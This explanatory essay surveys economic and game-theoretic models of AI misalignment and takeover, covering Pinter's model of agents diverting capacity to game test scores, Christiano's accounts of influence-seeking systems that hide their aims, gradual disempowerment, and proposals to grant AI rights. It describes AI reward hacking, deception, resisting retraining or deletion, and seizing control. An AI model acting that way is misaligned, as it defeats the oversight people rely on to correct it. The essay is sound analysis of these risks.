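Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a model in November 2026 to study whether prices alone could restrain misaligned agents. In the model, each company owns a fixed amount of AI capacity and puts an agent in charge of it. The agent uses some of the capacity for the company's work and diverts the rest to raising a score the company doesn't care about, for example by passing a test without doing the job. The company knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

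Pinter assumes that the agent cares about both the company's profit and the score. It therefore keeps diverting capacity until the next unit would be worth as much in useful work as in score:

*m* × γ*Y*/*a* = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*).

On the left, *Y* is output, *a* is the capacity left for useful work, γ measures how much output depends on that capacity, and *m* is the share of profits the company expects to keep. On the right, *b* is the capacity the agent diverts, ψ is how much it values the score, and *b*₀ controls how quickly the benefit to the agent of diverting more falls. The left side grows as useful capacity becomes scarce, and the right side shrinks as the agent diverts more.

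Falling wages strengthen this restraint. If agents everywhere divert more, companies produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of restraining the agents.

The restraint can fail when diversion endangers everyone. Pinter assumes that a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. He cites the Hugging Face attack as the kind of harm that spreads beyond one company. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion, useful work looks less rewarding, so they divert more and make a disaster more likely.

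With one set of numbers, the same economy has three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of its capacity. By Pinter's formula for risk, the chance of disaster is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the last. The example is deliberately extreme because a disaster destroys 99% of output. Pinter also asked four language models for more plausible numbers. Each of their twelve central answers gave a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1% and 7% of capacity and a chance of disaster of at most 1.3%. Of the 36 other scenarios the models supplied, two had chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

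Asking AI systems how badly AI systems will behave is a weak way to measure their behavior, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory. The model's low diversion also came largely from assumptions in those answers. More basically, prices restrain an agent only if it cares about profit. In the model, an agent that didn't would divert everything it had. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score and had no business to protect, so no change in wages or prices would have given them a reason to stop. The model also keeps the agents' aims fixed, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with how competition changes them.

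In the model, putting many copies under common control could lead to either more or less diversion than having many separate agents, depending on which of two effects is larger. A single controller that runs the AI of many companies would recognise that diversion raises the risk for all of them, which discourages it. But it would also recognise that diversion lowers the wages those companies pay, which makes diversion cheaper.

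Companies can also buy too much AI capacity, because each ignores the risk that its own agents create for others. In an economy with one industry, people would be better off if every company cut its capacity slightly, but with two industries the same cut can leave them worse off. In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work it hasn't done. Spending more on checks doesn't always help, because the extra useful work raises wages and weakens the discipline from prices. But if every company moved a little money from buying capacity to checking the agents it already had, diversion would fall and people would be better off.

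## How a conflict could unfold without a sudden takeoff

Prices, inspections and hidden tests take time to work, so they are most useful if AI improves gradually. Developers can then find a fault in one model, retrain that model, and test the next one for the same fault. Rival companies will also have systems of similar ability, so no single system can easily overpower the rest, and people can use one company's models to check another's. Warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face can come while people can still correct the systems involved.

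The causes of conflict remain even if AI progress is gradual. Training can reward the wrong thing, and companies gain by replacing people. A system with the goal of gaining power could still behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. Slow change also gives people time to become dependent on AI. If agents ran a power grid for 20 years, few engineers might remain who could run it without them.

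### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described two ways that AI could go badly wrong over years instead of days. One begins with the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. It is easier to count reported crimes than to know how many crimes took place, and easier to tell whether an advertisement persuaded someone than whether it helped them learn the truth.

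Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Better patrols would prevent 100 crimes, cutting the recorded number to 540. A more tedious reporting form would prevent none, but if it reduced reporting to 50%, the recorded number would fall to 500. A police force that judged itself by recorded crime would choose the form. People already make this mistake, but AI can search through far more policies than people can, so it is more likely to find ones that improve the figure without making anyone safer.

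Christiano expected the same thing to happen throughout society. Companies would use AI to raise profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Governments would use it to produce laws that seemed to solve problems. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having an effect on the world.

At first, people would notice these failures and choose better measures. The city could survey its residents instead of counting reports, until the system found ways to make residents feel safe without protecting them. Each correction would make the arrangement more complicated. Eventually people would need AI to design the corrections, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be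 getting richer for a while. A country that stopped using such systems would fall behind its rivals.

This could all happen without any AI system having goals of its own. The software that chose the reporting form might keep no memory of the job after finishing it. The conflict would be between people and institutions whose aims had drifted from theirs, and AI would make those institutions much better at pursuing the wrong aims.

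### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other account does require AI systems to have wants. Training is a search for systems that score well, and it may happen to produce one that seeks influence. That system will score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more important jobs. Developers therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do what they intended. Seeming well behaved also becomes the best way for a system to gain influence if people use that impression to decide which systems get more responsibility.

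Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Instrumental convergence makes them more likely, but training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

Influence-seeking systems would at first be useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People would fix the fault each time. But if they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into addressing the underlying problem.

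Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have much less reason to cooperate. A war or serious cyberattack could set off the first failures, which would put more systems into unfamiliar situations and cause further failures. Control could also disappear without any visible disaster. Generals might give an order to an automated army and find that it did nothing and that nobody they called on could help.

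In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that descriptions like these mislead readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. If every effective army is automated, then AI systems that take people's resources do so with military force that people can't resist. AI could therefore progress gradually, and the final loss of control could still be fast and violent.

The behaviour of AI systems so far fits the account about measurement better than the account about influence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and researchers have found little sign of a lasting drive for power in real incidents. This is only modest reassurance, because a system that was good at seeking influence would hide its aims, but the absence of evidence is not a reason to believe the account about influence.

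### When society no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that could leave people powerless even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems need people to function.

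In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work companies need. If AI does that work, less money reaches households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. The effect on wages depends on how scarce computing power remains, but even well-paid people could lose influence if their share of total spending fell.

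Governments also need people. Suppose a school programme costs $5 billion a year and eventually raises tax revenue by $8 billion. Even a ruler who cared nothing for the citizens would fund it. If automation cut the extra revenue to $1 billion, the programme would survive only if the ruler valued education or feared the voters. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would make such refusals less likely and revolts easier to prevent.

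Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas could spread only through people and an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a hostile and emotional character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and developers trained later models on text that included them. Even models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

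These systems might not correct one another. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens. But citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies that profited from AI would also spend some of the profits lobbying against restrictions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence relative to AI from becoming worse off in absolute terms. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People are now twice as rich as before. But if people and AI-run businesses spend the same proportion of their money on land, and land goes to the highest bidder, people end up with only a fifth of the land. Those who own land can keep it or sell it at a good price, but tenants have to leave. The same could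 happen with energy, and in the worst case people couldn't afford enough of either to live.

This process could happen even if no AI system were an agent or had wants of its own. Managers, officials and customers could bring it about by each making choices that benefited themselves, so making every AI system obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent it. If AI systems also wanted land or energy for themselves, they would add to the existing pressure.

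Some historical evidence supports this mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample at best. It has a great deal of oil and remains a healthy democracy, but it was already democratic when it found the oil, and it still relies heavily on taxing workers. No country has yet had an economy that could do without most of its people.

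*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that people will put up with losing power. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People react to what they expect a technology to do, so they might organise against AI long before it made them powerless. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

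The criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural resistance. They expect these to be mostly temporary, because they sacrifice economic gains and work badly unless many countries adopt them. The disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be. Resistance would probably be strongest early on, while a strike could still stop production. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he describes a major social conflict that the mere expectation of advanced AI might set off.

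### Why two sides might fight when both would lose

Different goals don't by themselves explain why people and AI systems would fight. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides want, so rational opponents should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Suppose people and an AI system dispute resources worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning everything, and a fight would cost each of them 10. Each side can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

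Bargaining can fail if the sides misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Gradual progress makes the problem of trust worse. Suppose both sides know that in a few years the AI system will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then expect 80 from a fight, so people can hope to keep at most 20. If people fight now, they can expect 40, so they will prefer to fight unless the AI system can convince them that it won't use its strength later. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

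A peaceful outcome could also be terrible for people. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning a fight over resources worth 100, and the damage to each side would be only 1, it would expect to gain 98 on average by fighting. It might therefore accept a bargain, but only one that left people with 2 or less. A peaceful takeover could look like this, with people giving way at each step because resisting would leave them with even less.

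### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein model the danger as a game between people and AI systems that have different goals and can anticipate what people will do. They assume the systems are moderately powerful, so people can't reliably control them, but the systems can't be sure of defeating people. Under current law, such a system would be its owner's property. If it shared 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The system would have a reason to resist, and the police and the government would take the owner's side.

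People and AI systems can each attack or hold back. Attacks by people include shutting a system down or retraining it. Attacks by AI include anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | Each side gets 3,000 | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 |
| People attack | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 | Each side gets 1,000 |

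If the AI system holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for people whatever the AI system does, and the same reasoning applies to the AI system. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

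The game's outcome depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first is a great advantage and that total victory is worth more than peace. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including one in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to. They also treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, but real AI systems might not act as a single side. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to join the attack and others tried to stop it.

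A right not to be deleted seems the obvious remedy. Owners could still make the AI system work for them nearly all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better than before. Suppose this gives the system an amount *t* out of the 5,000 that people would get from a successful attack. The system will obey if *t* is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People will prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone if

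5,000 − *t* > 3,000,

which means *t* has to be less than 2,000. Any amount between 1,000 and 2,000 would therefore keep the peace. But if victory were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount would work, because giving the system more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI system would also have good reason to fear that people would repeal the right, since every improvement in its treatment costs them something.

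### How contracts could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts could enforce millions of small bargains like this, but a contract in which people and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because the loser of a war would have no court to go to.

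In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Unlike the right not to be deleted, trade benefits both sides, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity.

However, contracts don't make peace certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it is still better off attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Let *V* be what lasting trade is worth to each side, and *p* the probability that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is the better choice when

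*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is the same as *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

| What lasting trade is worth to each side | How likely the other side must be to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

The trust required therefore falls from almost complete, when trade is worth only slightly more than victory, to hardly any, when trade is very valuable. The relationship also has to last. If there were a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading would end for some other reason, the expected total from trading would be 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and victory would again be worth more than trade.

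Under the proposal, people would also lose one of the main advantages of gradual progress. In the model, retraining counts as an attack, so to keep the peace, people would have to give up a standard way of correcting a faulty system.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He contrasts it with AI control, a research programme advocated by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris that aims to stop unaligned systems from escaping or undermining safety measures. Barnett suggests people could instead grant AI agents the autonomy they ask for. The long-term aim would be to bring them into the legal system with many of the rights adults have, including ownership of themselves.

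Barnett's argument applies even to an AI system that wants only paperclips. If it has roughly human abilities and can't own anything, it may have to deceive people to make any paperclips. If it can earn money and buy a factory, theft and violence become bad strategies, because the system can't make paperclips if people catch it and switch it off. Few goals involve breaking the law for its own sake, so Barnett thinks good laws could give most unaligned systems a reason to cooperate.

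Critics reply that owning a factory doesn't remove the temptation to commit a profitable crime. Suppose an AI system could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease that harms only people, but would lose everything if caught. With a 40% chance of being caught, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it had before. The crime lowers its expected wealth only if the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. Most people would never consider such a plan, whatever the odds, and the critics think society relies on this restraint much more than Barnett acknowledges.

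Barnett thinks our respect for property and contracts is mostly cultural. People adopted these customs because they worked, and AI systems that face similar problems might adopt them for the same reason. This is plausible for customs that protect AI systems from each other, but it is less clear why they would adopt customs that also protected people if people had become too weak to punish anyone who broke them.

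### When a superintelligence would hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), University of Mississippi economist Thompson considers an AI system that is far stronger than people and gives no weight to their welfare. The system needs zinc to make paperclips, and people produce zinc. Thompson asks when the system would steal everything and when it would restrain itself.

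If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the system buys its zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so it takes less in order to keep them. If it has no rivals and people have nowhere to go, it may still prefer to tax them, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by stealing everything, *s* what it can steal in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from taxes. It chooses taxes when

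δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*),

where δ measures its patience, as the value of a tonne of zinc next year compared with a tonne now. If stealing yields 100 tonnes and then 10 a year, and taxes yield 40 a year, it will tax people as long as δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a system that can live indefinitely to be patient. Short-sighted AI, which some researchers favour because it has less reason to seek power, would be more dangerous in this situation if it had power already.

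In Thompson's last case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves until the system pays them in advance for more. If the system is patient enough, it pays, and people receive the market price. By the model's payoffs, people do better in this case than under taxation, although Thompson presents it as the bleakest.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI system nor escape it, and the system is also short-sighted. But people could avoid the worst outcome and still live badly. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient owner feeds and educates people because healthy slaves produce more.

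The model also depends on people producing something the AI system wants and can't easily get without them. Suppose the system could replace people with machines that produced 50 tonnes a year from the same mines. Stealing would then yield 100 tonnes in the first year and 50 in each later year, which is better than 40 a year however patient the system is. Thompson considers a self-sufficient system only briefly and suggests that people could pay it to stop pollution or other harm, but a system that needed nothing from people would have no use for their payment.

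### Outbidding, voting and taking rights back

The same problem affects the other proposals. Salib and Goldstein accept that very powerful AI systems might need nothing from people and have little to fear from attacking them. They argue that comparative advantage could keep people useful for a long time, but this depends on computing power staying scarce. People could also live on what they own, but a person who owns valuable land and produces nothing is safe only while others respect property, and is more tempting to rob than someone who owns nothing.

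Barnett argues that AI systems would have less reason to harm people as people became less important, much as modern governments have little reason to fear hunter-gatherers. One objection is that people don't fear most wild animals but still destroy their homes to use the land. Barnett replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. Powerful AI systems might also protect weaker beings because they expected to become weaker than their own successors. This last reason works only if the successors would care how their predecessors had behaved.

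Even AI systems that obeyed every law could leave people with little influence, for example by outbidding them for land and energy. If every copy of a model also had a vote, the 4 million copies that OpenAI could run at the end of 2025 would outnumber New Zealand's voters, and OpenAI could run more before the next election. Salib and Goldstein leave political rights out of their proposal, which they think doesn't need them. But money buys political influence without votes, and American corporations already spend it on campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, nearly the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein recommend. Property rights could make a war with AI less likely but speed up gradual disempowerment.

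Deciding when to grant AI systems rights is difficult for a related reason. In the game, contracts keep the peace only if AI systems believe that people won't cancel them, so rights that people could easily withdraw would do little good. But granting irrevocable rights too early would be a serious mistake. Today's models show little evidence of lasting wants they would make sacrifices for. Giving them property could enrich whoever controlled their instructions, and those people would lobby to keep the arrangement. If people waited until AI systems were strong enough to fight, however, the systems might not believe any offer.

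Salib and Goldstein reply that property would make AI systems easier to govern, because a system that owns something can be fined. A fine deters a system only if it has a later use for the money, so this argument also assumes that AI systems have lasting goals. People could test that assumption by offering AI systems small contracts, with strict limits on what they could own, and observing whether the risk of losing money changed their behaviour.

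### Hanson on the drift of values

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about emulations, questions whether people should be so worried about AI with different values. He argues that each generation's values have drifted from those of its ancestors. Medieval Europeans would have hated much of what their descendants believe about religion and marriage, and our distant descendants would probably appall us even if nobody built AI. People create AI systems and train them on human culture, so Hanson regards them as another kind of descendant and thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of the future in general.

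AI could make the drift in values much faster. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's values. After ten generations, about 35% of the original values remain (0.9¹⁰). That takes 250 years if a human generation lasts 25 years, but only five years if a new generation of AI arrives every six months, so the people who started the process would live to see the result. Nobody can really measure values this way, but the example shows why change that people accept over centuries might be intolerable within a decade.

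People may also reasonably prefer descendants who share their values. Parents try to pass on honesty and kindness to their children, and they can think this worthwhile without believing their own values are perfect. Past generations failed to control the future, but that doesn't oblige the present one to stop trying. Children also inherit much of their parents' nature along with their culture, so human values may have drifted within limits that wouldn't apply to AI. Living people also have interests of their own, such as keeping their homes and their votes, and they can defend these even if they accept that their grandchildren will disagree with them about almost everything.

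In essays that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Hanson argues that human culture is losing the pressures that used to weed out harmful customs, and that the resulting drift could eventually be catastrophic for human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same loss of pressure when culture no longer needs people to carry it. Hanson's argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that some change in values is normal than to the claim that people should accept whatever values AI systems turn out to have.
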